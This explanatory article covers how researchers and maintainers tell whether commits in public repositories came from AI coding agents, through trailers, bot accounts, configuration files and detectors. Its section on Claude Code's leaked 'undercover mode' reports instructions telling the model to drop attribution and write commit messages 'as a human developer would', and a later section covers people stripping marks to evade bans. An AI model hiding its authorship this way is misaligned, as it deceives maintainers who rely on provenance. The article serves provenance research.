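# Telling whether code in public repositories was written by AI agents

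## What does a public repository record about who wrote its code?

AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that edit files, run tests and can submit the finished change to a software project with little human help. Many projects keep their code in public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can read the code and its history of changes. The history has fields for names but no dedicated field for an agent's part in the work. Identifying that part therefore requires other evidence: labels that agents or their users attach to a change, the style of the code and its description, hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, or records that a tool saves during the writing. Researchers need this information to estimate how widely people use agents, and project maintainers need it to decide what to accept and whom to hold responsible.

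A repository's history may do little to settle who wrote its code. At open-tv, an open-source media player, a contributor proposed a change that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and nothing in its history named an agent. The maintainer closed the proposal as likely AI-generated. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, which shows only that many readers shared the suspicion. The contributor said that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report the case in *Agent or Human?* and find that the available evidence does not resolve the disagreement.

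### What Git stores

Git, the program that keeps the history in these repositories, saves work in units called commits. Each commit holds a pointer to a snapshot of the project's files, pointers to any commits directly before it, an author and a committer (each with a time), and a free-form message. Git displays the changed lines by comparing the snapshot with the previous one.

The author is the person who originated the change, and the committer is the person who put it into the repository, as a participant on an Eclipse developers' mailing list explained in 2011. They are often the same person, but King's *am* (2020), a fix in Git's own repository, lists Jeff King as the author and Junio Hamano, who committed it about eight hours later, as the committer. One of the bugs it fixed had made Git use the author's email address instead of the committer's.

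Both identities are plain text that Git takes from the `user.name` and `user.email` settings, which users fill in on their own machines. Environment variables override those settings, and a command-line option replaces the author for a single commit. Git doesn't require the name to take any particular form, and its manual says the name "has no effect on authentication". Login details are configured separately. A person could therefore commit under a stranger's name. More commonly, and without any deceit, an agent that runs the commit command on a developer's machine is recorded under the developer's name, because that is the name in the settings.

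Git identifies each commit by a checksum of its contents, which include the author field, so nobody can change that field afterwards without producing a different commit. The checksum doesn't show whether the name was right in the first place.

An agent's name can also appear in the commit message. Git recognises trailers, which are structured lines at the end of the message that look like email headers, such as `Signed-off-by: Alice <alice@example.com>`. A `Co-authored-by` trailer credits a further author, and several coding agents add one naming themselves. The person or program making the commit can add, change or leave out trailers, like any other text in the message. An attribution mark is any explicit sign of an agent in this data, whether a trailer, an author name or a bot account. An unmarked commit has no mark that an observer would recognise, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

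### Accounts and keys

A GitHub account is a different kind of evidence from an author field because the account holder has to log in. Contributors use an account to open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project. The account shows who submitted the commits, but their author fields may name somebody else.

A maintainer who accepts a pull request can keep its full history or use a squash merge, which combines its commits into one. Until December 2019, GitHub listed whoever opened the pull request as the sole author of the new commit, even if other people had written the original commits. It then began crediting every commit author as a co-author (*Improved attribution when squashing commits*, 2019), so the recorded authorship of a squashed contribution can depend on when it was merged. Squashing can also erase the original commit messages, including any mark an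 agent left in them.

Git also lets users add a cryptographic signature to a commit, which proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved it. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* presents signing as the remedy for users' freedom to set the author and committer themselves. GitHub labels a signed commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. By default, an unsigned commit gets no label, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. A `Signed-off-by` trailer, despite its name, involves no key and provides no such proof.

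Even a valid signature may not establish who wrote the code. If a committer signs a commit that names someone else as the author, and that person has turned on GitHub's stricter "vigilant mode", GitHub labels the commit "Partially verified" because the committer's signature does not guarantee the author's consent. Signatures can also be lost when a maintainer merges a contribution. With "rebase and merge", GitHub creates modified commits, which it cannot sign for the contributors because it does not have their private keys.

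A developer can approve a commit without having written it, so a signature does not necessarily show who wrote the code. Bots can sign commits as themselves on GitHub, and such a signature is good evidence that the commit came through the bot. But a developer can also set Git to sign every commit automatically. An agent working on that developer's machine, with access to the key, would then produce commits with the developer's valid signature.

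### From completion to cloud agents

People bring AI into their code in several ways, and the history reflects some of them much better than others.

Code completion tools suggest the next line or block inside an editor, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) consider it essentially impossible to know from a repository whether anyone used such a tool. Chat assistance is hardly more visible, because when a developer pastes a chatbot's code into a file, the history shows this only if the developer chooses to mention it. One earlier study they cite searched GitHub for explicit mentions of ChatGPT and had 467 instances to analyse.

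A coding agent runs a model in a loop. The model receives a task and calls a tool, such as a file search, a compiler or a test run. The agent's software runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The tools usually include a command line, which the agent can use to make commits and write their messages. If the agent runs on a developer's own machine, those commits normally appear under the developer's name, with or without a trailer that credits the agent. A cloud agent runs on a provider's servers. It may have its own GitHub account, open pull requests from that account and revise its work when a reviewer comments.

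Take an invented developer, Ana Ruiz, who needs to fix a small crash. If Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the fix on Ana's machine and adds its usual trailer, the stored commit looks like this:

```
tree 7c31e0...
parent e90a52...
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1790000000 +0200
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1790000000 +0200

Fix crash on empty playlist

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
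```

The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. The table shows how the same fix would appear if Ana had obtained it in other ways. Its last row uses Devin, a coding agent with its own GitHub account, made by the company Cognition.

| How Ana gets the fix | Author field | Trailer naming AI | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a completion | Ana Ruiz | None | Ana's |
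| Pastes from a chatbot | Ana Ruiz | None, unless Ana adds one | Ana's |
| Runs an agent on her machine | Usually Ana Ruiz | `Co-authored-by: Claude`, or none if Ana turns it off | Usually Ana's |
| Assigns the task to a cloud agent | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | Not needed | Usually the agent's; some agents submit as the user |

Without a trailer, the first three rows are identical to each other and to the record of a fix that Ana typed unaided. The open-tv case is difficult because the history would show the same names whether the contributor used autocompletion, as the contributor said, or an agent with its marks turned off, as a sceptic might suppose.

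### Degrees of authorship

Even when the history names an agent, the developer's involvement can vary widely. Developers can let an agent use every tool freely, approve each sensitive step or forbid some tools. They can also ask for a plan and correct it before any code exists. Robbes and colleagues describe an observational study of 19 developers using the agent Cursor, in which some tried to delegate the entire task while others worked with the agent to break it into subtasks and had it solve each one. Both approaches can produce commits with the same trailer. Commits contain only the end result, so readers have little way to judge how closely anyone supervised the work. The original instructions are generally missing too, unless someone assigned the agent a public issue (a task description on the project's page), which then served as the prompt.

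People also revise what agents produce. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code pull requests in which 45.1% of the merged ones had further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to project conventions. They also cite other work showing that people intervened more often by guiding agents and enforcing conventions than by editing the code directly, and that human developers made most of the later changes to agent-generated files.

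Git records authorship for each commit as a unit. If Ana takes thirty lines from an agent, deletes ten and adds five before committing, Git records the resulting twenty-five lines under one author. A trailer crediting the agent would be accurate but would not show which lines Ana wrote. A squash merge can mix the contributions further by combining a person's commits and an agent's commits into one.

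Whether AI was involved, which agent it was and who ran it are separate questions, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer the others. A file named `AGENTS.md`, which gives coding agents guidance in a repository, suggests that someone on the project uses agents or has tried to, but it doesn't show which agent they used or which commits it wrote. A commit from Devin's account identifies the agent, but the account name alone doesn't identify the operator, meaning the person or organisation that gave Devin its task and credentials. A verified signature from Ana's key points to Ana but doesn't show whether AI was involved. In the open-tv dispute, the parties knew which account had submitted the change but disagreed about how far AI had been involved.

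### How to read a detector's accuracy

For unmarked commits, researchers have built detectors, which are programs that estimate from content or style whether an agent produced something. Judging a detector requires several numbers. The agent share is the fraction of commits in a set that come from agents. Precision is the fraction of flagged commits that come from agents, and recall is the fraction of agent commits that the detector flags. ROC AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

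Horikawa and colleagues removed the marks from a large set of commits, 5.9% of which came from agents, and tested detectors on what remained. Their best detector on the full set had a ROC AUC of 0.859, which means it would rank a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But its precision was only 0.332 and its recall 0.497. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by humans, so about two in three flags would be wrong. It would also miss the other 30 agent commits.

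This result depends largely on the share of commits that come from agents. If agents had written half of the 1,000 commits and the detector made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 249 agent commits and 31 human ones, for a precision of roughly 0.89. Precision on an evenly balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision in a repository where agent commits are rare.

The labels behind such figures may also be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as human if it has no recognised mark and isn't caught by a filter for known bots, so some apparent false alarms may be unmarked agent commits. The open-tv commits would count as human under such a rule.

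## What marks do coding agents leave, and how accurate are they?

If a study treats unmarked commits as human work, its accuracy depends on its list of marks. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compiled such a list for twelve agents and checked by hand how often the marks were genuine. They searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub and other sites. They sorted the traces into four types: a bot's identity in the author field, text in the commit message, a suffix on the developer's name, and a configuration file in a repository with few or no marked commits.

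### Four types of trace

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin and Google's agent Jules commit under their own identities. The researchers detect these commits by looking for the agent's known email address or, for Devin, any author identity that contains `devin-ai-integration`. They call this a bot account, but the method uses only the author field that Git stores. It therefore works outside GitHub, though it doesn't verify that anyone logged in to the bot's account.

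Other agents leave the developer as the author and add text to the commit message. For Claude Code, Khosravani and Mockus search for a `Co-authored-by` trailer with the address `noreply@anthropic.com`, or for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". For Replit, an online coding service that commits its agent's work automatically, they search for "Generated by Replit" or a `Replit-Commit-Author:` trailer. The searches ignore capitalisation, because agents write both `Co-authored-by` and `Co-Authored-By`.

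Aider, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, adds a suffix to the developer's name, so Ana's commits would have the author `Ana Ruiz (aider)`. World of Code normally merges the names and addresses that one person uses into a single identity. This could hide the suffix, so the researchers search the original names instead. Some Aider users' commit messages also start with `aider:`, but many don't.

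In the remaining type, fewer than 0.5% of commits have a mark, and the main sign of the agent is a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`. The rule requires the file's path to end in exactly that name, so `CLAUDE.md.bak` would not count.

The type of trace an agent leaves can change as its makers change the agent. In a snapshot from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot almost entirely through configuration files. By October 2025, its cloud agent was committing under its own name. Claude Code leaves all three types of trace. It is occasionally listed as the author and much more often as a co-author, and its files are common.

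An agent's commits can also be missed if nobody searches for the right mark. The researchers report no Cursor commits, but they tested for a `[cursor]` suffix, which Cursor does not seem to use. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 for the address `cursoragent@cursor.com` and found about 40,700 matching commits.

### Assisted-by, branch names and session links

A `Co-authored-by` trailer lists the agent as an author, while `Assisted-by`, which the Linux kernel project asks for, lists it as a tool. The developer Edwin Török described the `Assisted-by` format in a reply to Anil Madhavapeddy, who had proposed a way to disclose AI use in OCaml code. It gives the agent's name, a colon and the model version, so Ana's might read `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5-5`. Török warned that kernel developers also use the trailer to credit analysis programs that involve no AI, such as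 `sparse`. A search for `Assisted-by` alone would therefore count some commits wrongly, because only the name-and-version pair identifies an AI tool.

Branch names are another sign. A branch is a named line of work in a repository, and contributors open each pull request from one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts its branch names with `codex/`, and several other agents follow the same pattern. Git doesn't store the branch name in the commit, so this evidence is in GitHub's pull request data but usually not in the commits.

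Some agents also link to a log of the session that produced the change. Every commit from Copilot's cloud agent now includes an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reviewer who can open the log can see why the agent made a change. Such links may be much less useful to outsiders. Codex puts one in its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that it leads to a page on OpenAI's servers that the public can't open.

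### What the main agents leave by default

The table lists the default marks of seven agents, and its dates refer to the marks in commits. The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *settings reference*, and those for Copilot's commits come from GitHub. The trailer for Codex comes from *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, an independent guide to Codex's command-line tool. Most of the other entries come from searches by Robbes and colleagues. They expect such conventions to change often, so the rows dated October 2025 may no longer be accurate.

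| Agent | In commits | On pull requests | Files | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Co-Authored-By` trailer with the model's name and `noreply@anthropic.com`; `Claude-Session` link from cloud or remotely controlled sessions | "Generated with Claude Code" in the description | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/` | November 2026 |
| Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot as author, the user as co-author, `Agent-Logs-Url` link | Its own account; `copilot/` branch | `copilot-instructions.md` | March 2026 |
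| Codex | `Co-authored-by: Codex <noreply@openai.com>` from the command-line tool | The user's account; `codex/` branch; often a `codex` label | `.codex/`; `AGENTS.md`, shared with other agents | Early 2026 |
| Cursor | `cursoragent@cursor.com` as author or co-author | The user's account; `cursor/` branch | `.cursor/`, `.cursorrules` | October 2025 |
| Devin | `devin-ai-integration[bot]` as author | Its own account; `devin/` branch | None in common use | October 2025 |
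| Jules | `google-labs-jules` as author or co-author | `jules/` branch | None in common use | October 2025 |
| Gemini | `gemini-cli`, `gemini-code-assist` or a model name such as "Gemini 2.5 Pro" | None in common use | `GEMINI.md`, `.gemini/` | October 2025 |

Commits by Copilot's cloud agent list the agent as the author and name the person who assigned the task as a co-author in the trailer. Usually the person is the author and the agent is the co-author, so a search that looked for agents only among co-authors would miss Copilot's commits.

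The name in Claude Code's trailer is normally the model in use, such as "Claude Sonnet 5". The name is just "Claude" if the program can't confirm the model's exact version, and "Claude Code" if it can't match the model to any Claude model, which can happen when someone connects another company's model to the tool. A commit credited to "Claude Code" may therefore contain no code from a Claude model. The email address is always the same, so it is safer to search for than the name. The phrase "Generated with Claude Code" is now less reliable for identifying commits, because the current default puts it only in pull request descriptions. An earlier default, which still appears in a copy of the settings called *attribution output*, also put it in the commit message.

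Codex's command-line tool has added its trailer since February 2026. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* explains that the tool's prompt instructs the model to include the trailer when it writes the commit message, rather than the tool inserting the text itself. The guide describes compliance as high but not absolute, so a commit can lack the trailer even when the user hasn't changed the default setting.

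### Checking the marks by hand

Khosravani and Mockus sampled the commits that each rule matched, read the full commit messages and labelled every match as correct, wrong or uncertain. They did this for two snapshots, one reaching October 2025 and one covering December 2025 to April 2026. They report 495 labels, but the samples they list add up to 485. The table shows the precision of each type of mark, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

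| Mark | October 2025 snapshot | April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bot identity | 100% of 92 (96.0–100) | 100% of 92 (96.0–100) |
| Text in the message | 75.0% of 80 (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% of 95 (83.0–94.9) |
| Suffix or name in the author field | 78.9% of 38 (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% of 38 (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% of 50 (81.2–96.8) |

Bot identities did best, as one would expect of long, distinctive strings that few people would type by accident.

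Much of the improvement in precision for message text came from Replit. In the earlier snapshot, a faulty Replit rule matched four commits, one of them correctly. The later sample used a repaired rule, and all 30 Replit matches were correct. Without Replit, precision rose from 77.6% to 86.2%, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The researchers see no strong evidence that changes in the agents themselves made the marks more or less reliable.

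The researchers aimed to sample 30 commits from each agent whose marks seemed most likely to change and eight from each of the others, regardless of how many commits the agent had. A rule that matches a few hundred commits can therefore lower the average about as much as one that matches hundreds of thousands, so these percentages also aren't the error rates of a whole census.

The errors in author names illustrate this. One rule matched "Claude" as an author's display name, which is also a common first name. All eight of its sampled matches were wrong in the first snapshot, and four of eight were wrong in the second. Without those eight matches, each snapshot has 30 labels, apparently all for Aider's suffix, with no errors in the first and one in the second. The suffix is therefore a much better mark than its row in the table suggests.

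Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, used a looser rule and got a better result. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author contained "claude", "cursor" or "copilot", and they also searched for the names of other popular agents. They inspected 500 of the matches and found them all correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. The rule would also match a person named Claude, but they searched only repositories that already contained files for Claude, Cursor or Copilot, where an author called "Claude" is far more likely to be the agent. The same rule would probably be less accurate across all of GitHub.

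### Rules that match too much or too little

The word "codex" caused a similar problem in commit messages. Khosravani and Mockus first accepted any message that contained it, which wrongly included commits about repositories and data fields with "codex" in their names. They removed these false matches by narrowing the rule to "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli". But neither phrase occurs in the trailer that Codex's command-line tool began adding in February 2026, so their April 2026 snapshot probably contains clearly marked Codex commits that the rule missed.

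Such an omission can be large. The faulty rule for Replit searched only for "Generated by Replit" and found four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After the researchers added the `Replit-Commit-Author:` trailer, they found 312,705 in the same data. Checking precision can't reveal this kind of failure because it covers only the commits a rule has matched. Nobody has measured the recall of these marks against a full record of agent use in public repositories, because no such record exists. Khosravani and Mockus therefore describe their combined counts as a lower bound.

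### Instruction files as evidence

An instruction file applies to a whole project, so it supports a weaker conclusion than a mark on a commit. Khosravani and Mockus judged 46 of 50 sampled configuration files to be what their names suggested. They also checked whether projects with such files used the agent. Of the 21,078 projects in the April 2026 snapshot that contained `CLAUDE.md` or a `.claude/` directory, 13,407 (63.6%) also had at least one commit with a Claude mark.

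The other 36.4% may include people who set up the agent but never used it, and people who used it without leaving marks. The researchers therefore treat 63.6% as a minimum for active use. Robbes and colleagues similarly found, across agents, that more than 40% of the projects with any sign of an agent had no sign in their commits.

The absence of a file is even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, team members share `CLAUDE.md` and `.claude/settings.json` through the repository, but a developer can also keep a personal `CLAUDE.md` in a home directory, which applies to all of their projects without appearing in the repositories. Git ignores the local settings file by default. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files have Git set to ignore all of them.

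File names can also be ambiguous. Aider's guidance is often in a file called `CONVENTIONS.md`, but many projects use that name for advice to human programmers. Khosravani and Mockus count `AGENTS.md` as a sign of Codex, but it is safer to treat it as generic, as Robbes and colleagues do, because it is a shared standard that several agents read.

### Reading several signals at once

Project maintainers can run these checks with ready-made software. CHAOSS, a group that develops ways to measure the health of open-source projects, publishes a library, now called `disclosure`, that looks for several kinds of mark together. CHAOSS's *ai-detection-action* (2026), an earlier version, gives every match one of three confidence levels:

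- High confidence covers known bot addresses, co-author trailers with an AI tool's address, and session identifiers that occur together with other known trailers.
- Medium confidence covers patterns in the message, such as Aider's prefix or the Claude Code footer.
- Low confidence covers any mention of a tool's name, in a commit message or a pull request description.

The software can also recognise a GitHub bot by the number in its email address, which stays the same if the bot's name changes.

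The tool can add an "ai-detected" label to pull requests. By default, it labels even low-confidence matches and scans the description too, so a contributor who wrote "I did not use Copilot" could receive the label. Maintainers who want to act on the result can raise the confidence threshold. The label's name is also misleading, because the tool finds signs that someone disclosed using AI and can't determine whether anyone used it. Gautam Kumar, a contributor, rewrote the help text to explain this after a maintainer commented.

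### The AIDev dataset

Much research on agents uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that relies on simpler rules. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe how they assembled its first version with one GitHub search for each of five agents:

- Codex: the branch name starts with `codex/`.
- Cursor: the branch name starts with `cursor/`.
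- Copilot: the branch name starts with `copilot/`, and the account that opened the pull request is Copilot's.
- Devin: the account is `devin-ai-integration[bot]`.
- Claude Code: the text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

They also set a start date for each agent, to exclude pull requests from before its release.

The current version of the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, up to 1 August 2025. For the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with over 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like), it also includes comments, reviews, linked issues and the changed lines of 88,576 commits. A language model has sorted these pull requests by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

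Some of the five labels are more reliable than others. Devin's and Copilot's depend on an account that only the agent should be able to use. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), the other three agents open pull requests from the developer's own account, so their labels depend on text that anyone could type. For example, the dataset would count a programmer who fixed a text cursor on a branch called `cursor/blink-fix` as a Cursor user. For Claude Code, missed pull requests are a greater risk than false matches. By default, it now puts the co-author trailer in commits and a different phrase, "Generated with Claude Code", in the pull request description, so searching descriptions for the trailer would miss many of its pull requests today.

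The rules also affect the human side of comparisons. In the first version, Li and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with 6,628 others that they treated as human because they had excluded the agents' pull requests from the pool. Those 6,628 could include agent work that the searches missed.

### What a mark leaves out

Even a genuine mark doesn't show which lines in a commit the agent wrote, and squash merging spreads the mark over more code. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026) gives the example of Renovate, a tool for updating software dependencies, whose maintainers use squash merges, so a single AI-assisted change associates everything in the pull request with AI. The post's author prefers to credit models in individual, small commits to keep the label close to the code it describes.

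A mark also stays when people rewrite the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) discusses a pull request from Claude Code that developers improved in several later commits. The pull request's description would have said "Generated with Claude Code" no matter how much of the agent's code remained.

Khosravani and Mockus tried to estimate how often a person had written a commit that credited an agent. Of the 146 commits that their message rules matched correctly, they judged that only seven were written by a person who added the agent as a co-author. But the evidence they describe, the full commit message and a link to the project, doesn't show who typed each line. They recommend treating such commits as ones an agent touched, and the co-author trailer can't establish more than that.

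GitHub reviews are weak evidence of how closely anyone checked the work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that in AIDev's more detailed subset, 39.7% of agent pull requests drew a comment or review from an account other than the one that opened them, and 24.2% received a formal review. The rest may also have been checked. If Ana runs Codex, reads every line it produces and opens the pull request from her own account, her checking leaves no trace.

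More detailed labels could fill some of these gaps. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes adding lines to the commit message that would record the AI's role (such as "bug-fixing" or "code-generation"), its responses, and the number of tokens (small units of text) it processed. Developers could put the same information in Git notes, which are attached to a commit but stored outside its message. Someone reading Ana's commit would then know what she had used the agent for, but not which lines it wrote or whether she had read them.

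## Why do agent commits end up with no mark, or a false one?

Most agent marks are ordinary text in a commit message. Of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found in their October 2025 snapshot, only 28,154 had Anthropic's address in the author field. For the other 822,000 or so, only a line or two in the message connects the commit with the agent. If the agent doesn't write that text, or somebody removes it, the commit looks like any other by the same developer.

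### Commits that never had a mark

An agent can mark a commit only if it makes the commit. Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to fix a crash, looks over the changed files and then runs the commit command herself. Her commit message has no trailer naming the agent, even though the agent wrote the code. This is common with tools built into an editor, because developers often let the assistant change the files and then commit through the editor's menu.

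Some tools seem to leave no marks in commits. In their December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 3,601 projects with a configuration file for Windsurf, an AI code editor, but no commits with a Windsurf mark.

When an agent runs under the developer's own account, GitHub has no separate login to show for it. The only evidence left is text, such as a branch name or a line in the description, which the developer can edit before anyone else reads it.

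### Marks as a setting

Many agents that mark their commits let users change or remove the marks. Anthropic says users can customise or disable Claude Code's default marks. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, Codex's command-line tool accepts replacement text and inserts it into the commit message word for word. Crush, a terminal-based agent, adds a co-author trailer and a "Generated with" line by default, but *feat*, the code change that introduced its settings, made both optional.

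Replacement text can be clear to a human reader and still be missed by a search. One example in Anthropic's documentation credits a co-author called "AI" with an address at `example.com`, which a search for `noreply@anthropic.com` would not find.

A company could also remove the marks from all of its developers' commits, or require them, because Claude Code lets an employer's settings override those of the user and the project. Missing marks are therefore likely to cluster by company and by project, so researchers can't assume that marked commits are a random sample of all agent commits.

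The setting affects only new commits, according to the website VelvetShark. If Ana changes it in June but keeps using the agent as much as before, a monthly chart of the marks would make it look as if she had stopped using it in June. Niall Maher, in *How to Disable Claude Code Attribution*, also mentions a bug that made Claude Code occasionally ignore the setting, so a developer who has turned the marks off may still leave a few.

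### One pull request through a squash merge

A mark that reaches the pull request can still disappear when the maintainer accepts the pull request. Suppose Ana's fix grows to three commits. Claude Code makes the first, which handles an empty playlist, and the third, which handles a playlist deleted during playback. Both have Claude Code's trailer. Ana writes the second, a test, by hand. She opens the pull request from her own account, and the description ends with "Generated with Claude Code".

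The maintainer squashes the three commits and keeps only the pull request's title as the message. The project's main branch gains a single commit:

```
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
committer GitHub <noreply@github.com>

Fix crashes with missing playlists (#412)
```

| Evidence | On the pull request's page | In the new commit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name | Yes | Yes, as the only author |
| Claude's trailer on two of the three commits | Yes, in the original commits | No |
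| "Generated with Claude Code" | Yes, in the description | No |
| Ana's authorship of the test | Yes, as a separate commit without a trailer | No, the test is part of the combined change |
| Link between the two records | | Yes, the number 412 |

The number identifies the pull request, where GitHub keeps the original commits even after someone deletes the branch. Researchers can therefore recover the mark from pull request data, but not from a copy of the Git history alone, such as the archive of commits and files that Khosravani and Mockus used.

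Whether Claude's trailer survives depends on what the maintainer does with the message. If the maintainer keeps the text of the original messages, the trailer stays and now covers Ana's test as well. It may also end up in the middle of the combined message, where a text search would find it but Git would not, because Git recognises trailers only at the end. An agent's name is less likely to be lost if the agent commits under it. GitHub now credits every commit author in a squash merge, so if Devin had made the commits, its name would normally appear on the new one.

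Khosravani and Mockus think squash merges explain why Codex and Cursor open many pull requests but hardly appear in the study's commit data. That is plausible, but the study's search rules also missed marks that both agents have used, and its figures can't separate the two causes.

### Rebases and copied patches

A rebase replays a series of commits on top of newer code. A plain rebase normally keeps each commit's message, including its trailers. But developers also use rebases to tidy their work, by rewriting messages or by folding one commit into another and discarding the second message. If Ana folds the agent's commit into one of her own this way before she publishes the branch, the trailer is lost before anyone else sees it. Nobody can look it up on a pull request page, as they could after the squash merge above.

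Copying a patch can lose the original commit's author and message. Git can export both along with the changes, but people often copy only the changed lines. If a maintainer applies those lines to an older version of the software and commits them, Git records the maintainer as the author.

### When VS Code credited Copilot by default

In 2026 Microsoft tried to mark AI-generated code even when the developer makes the commit, by having its code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), track which edits came from Copilot and add a trailer to the commit. On 6 March, GitHub (2026) listed the feature among the changes up to version 1.110. The feature was initially off, as It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* explains, and in April a Microsoft product manager, Courtney Webster, submitted the change that turned it on.

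Microsoft gave its own account in issue 314311 of the VS Code repository. Version 1.117 turned the setting on for all AI-generated code. A bug then made the editor credit Copilot on commits that Copilot had not touched, even for people who had disabled the AI features. Version 1.118 narrowed the default to chat and agent work, which Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* announced as a new feature. After developers objected, Microsoft turned the setting back off and fixed the faulty detection.

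Dmitriy Vasyura, who approved the change of default, apologised for not scrutinising it enough, according to It's FOSS. Vasyura denied any ill intent and said that some customers expect such a feature and many similar tools have one.

The false trailers remain in commit histories after the bug is fixed. Removing one means replacing its commit and every later commit built on it, and few shared projects will do that to correct one line. Git doesn't record which editor someone used, so researchers can't identify the affected commits by editor version. The safest course is to treat `Co-authored-by: Copilot` on commits from that spring as doubtful unless other evidence supports it.

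The correction also means that Copilot's edits in VS Code again leave no trailer unless the user turns the setting on. But Copilot's cloud agent commits under its own name, so whether Copilot's work is marked can depend on whether the developer used the agent or the editor.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code (Scientific American, *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*). The code was for Claude Code, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions (Fortune, 2026). Developers who read it found an "undercover mode" that left out AI attribution when Anthropic staff used the agent in outside repositories.

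The file that defines the mode is in Tangled's *source dump of claude code*, a copy on a code-hosting site. The mode works only in the builds that Anthropic makes for its staff. In those builds it is on unless the program has confirmed that the repository is on a list of internal ones, and employees can force it on but not off. The model then receives instructions to keep certain things out of commit messages and pull requests:

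- codenames and version numbers of unreleased models
- names of internal projects, tools and chat channels
- the phrase "Claude Code", and any mention of being an AI
- co-author lines and any other attribution

The instructions also tell the model to write commit messages "as a human developer would".

The mode may be meant to protect company secrets, as comments in the file say. Claude Code's usual trailer includes the model's name, which could by itself reveal an unreleased model. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may have let Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners without revealing it. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News called the discovery a "nothingburger" because most of the instructions concern internal names and ordinary users can already remove the co-author line.

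Others read it as concealment of AI authorship. Scientific American reports that Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, accepted hiding codenames but said that having the AI "actively pretend to be human is a different thing". In *banning all Anthropic employees*, the free-software developer Joey Hess (joeyh) accused the company of making tools that falsify the origin of patches. He argued that any project requiring a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors state that they have the right to submit their code, should refuse contributions from Anthropic's staff.

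The text of the file supports both readings. Preventing leaks explains most of the list, but the instructions also exclude a trailer crediting plain "Claude", which would have revealed no codename. A maintainer who received such a commit couldn't have learned from its message that an agent had worked on it. The employee could have known the mode was on, since the program includes a one-time notice for when it turns on automatically, and nothing in the file would stop them from adding a disclosure by hand.

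Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained undercover mode in public. In its statement on the leak, reported by Fortune, the company blamed a packaging mistake and denied a security breach, but did not mention the mode. It also did not answer a request for comment from Scientific American, whose article describes the mode without mentioning that it was for staff only. Because of that restriction, the mode can't explain missing marks among Claude Code's ordinary users. Outsiders can't tell how many commits it affected, because those commits have no mark to count.

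### Why people leave the marks out

A project that bans AI-generated code may reject a contribution marked as an agent's work without reading it, so a contributor who wants the code accepted has a reason to leave out the mark.

Employers' rules can have the same effect. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that, during the VS Code episode, one user complained that an unexpected Copilot trailer could wrongly make it look as if they had used AI their company had not approved. A developer who had in fact used unapproved AI would have more to fear from an accurate trailer.

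Embarrassment is a milder version of this. VelvetShark promises readers that, without the mark, they will no longer have to explain an AI co-author to their team. Teammates who see the mark may ask how much of the work a person did themselves, and some people would rather not be asked, even where AI is allowed.

Other developers object to the mark itself. Maher calls it "AI advertising", and the default text does put a company's product name, sometimes with a link, into a project's permanent history. A developer could dislike that and still be willing to tell a maintainer about using AI.

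Some people also think it is wrong to credit an agent as an author. A commenter on Hacker News described language models as tools and wanted the human to appear responsible for accepting their output. On this view, an agent should not be listed as a co-author, just as a compiler is not. Whether to list the agent depends on what the author field is for. If it identifies the person who must answer for the code, Ana's name is enough. If it is meant to tell readers how the code was produced, leaving out the agent omits information they may want. Another commenter in the discussion wanted both the agent and the model recorded for each commit.

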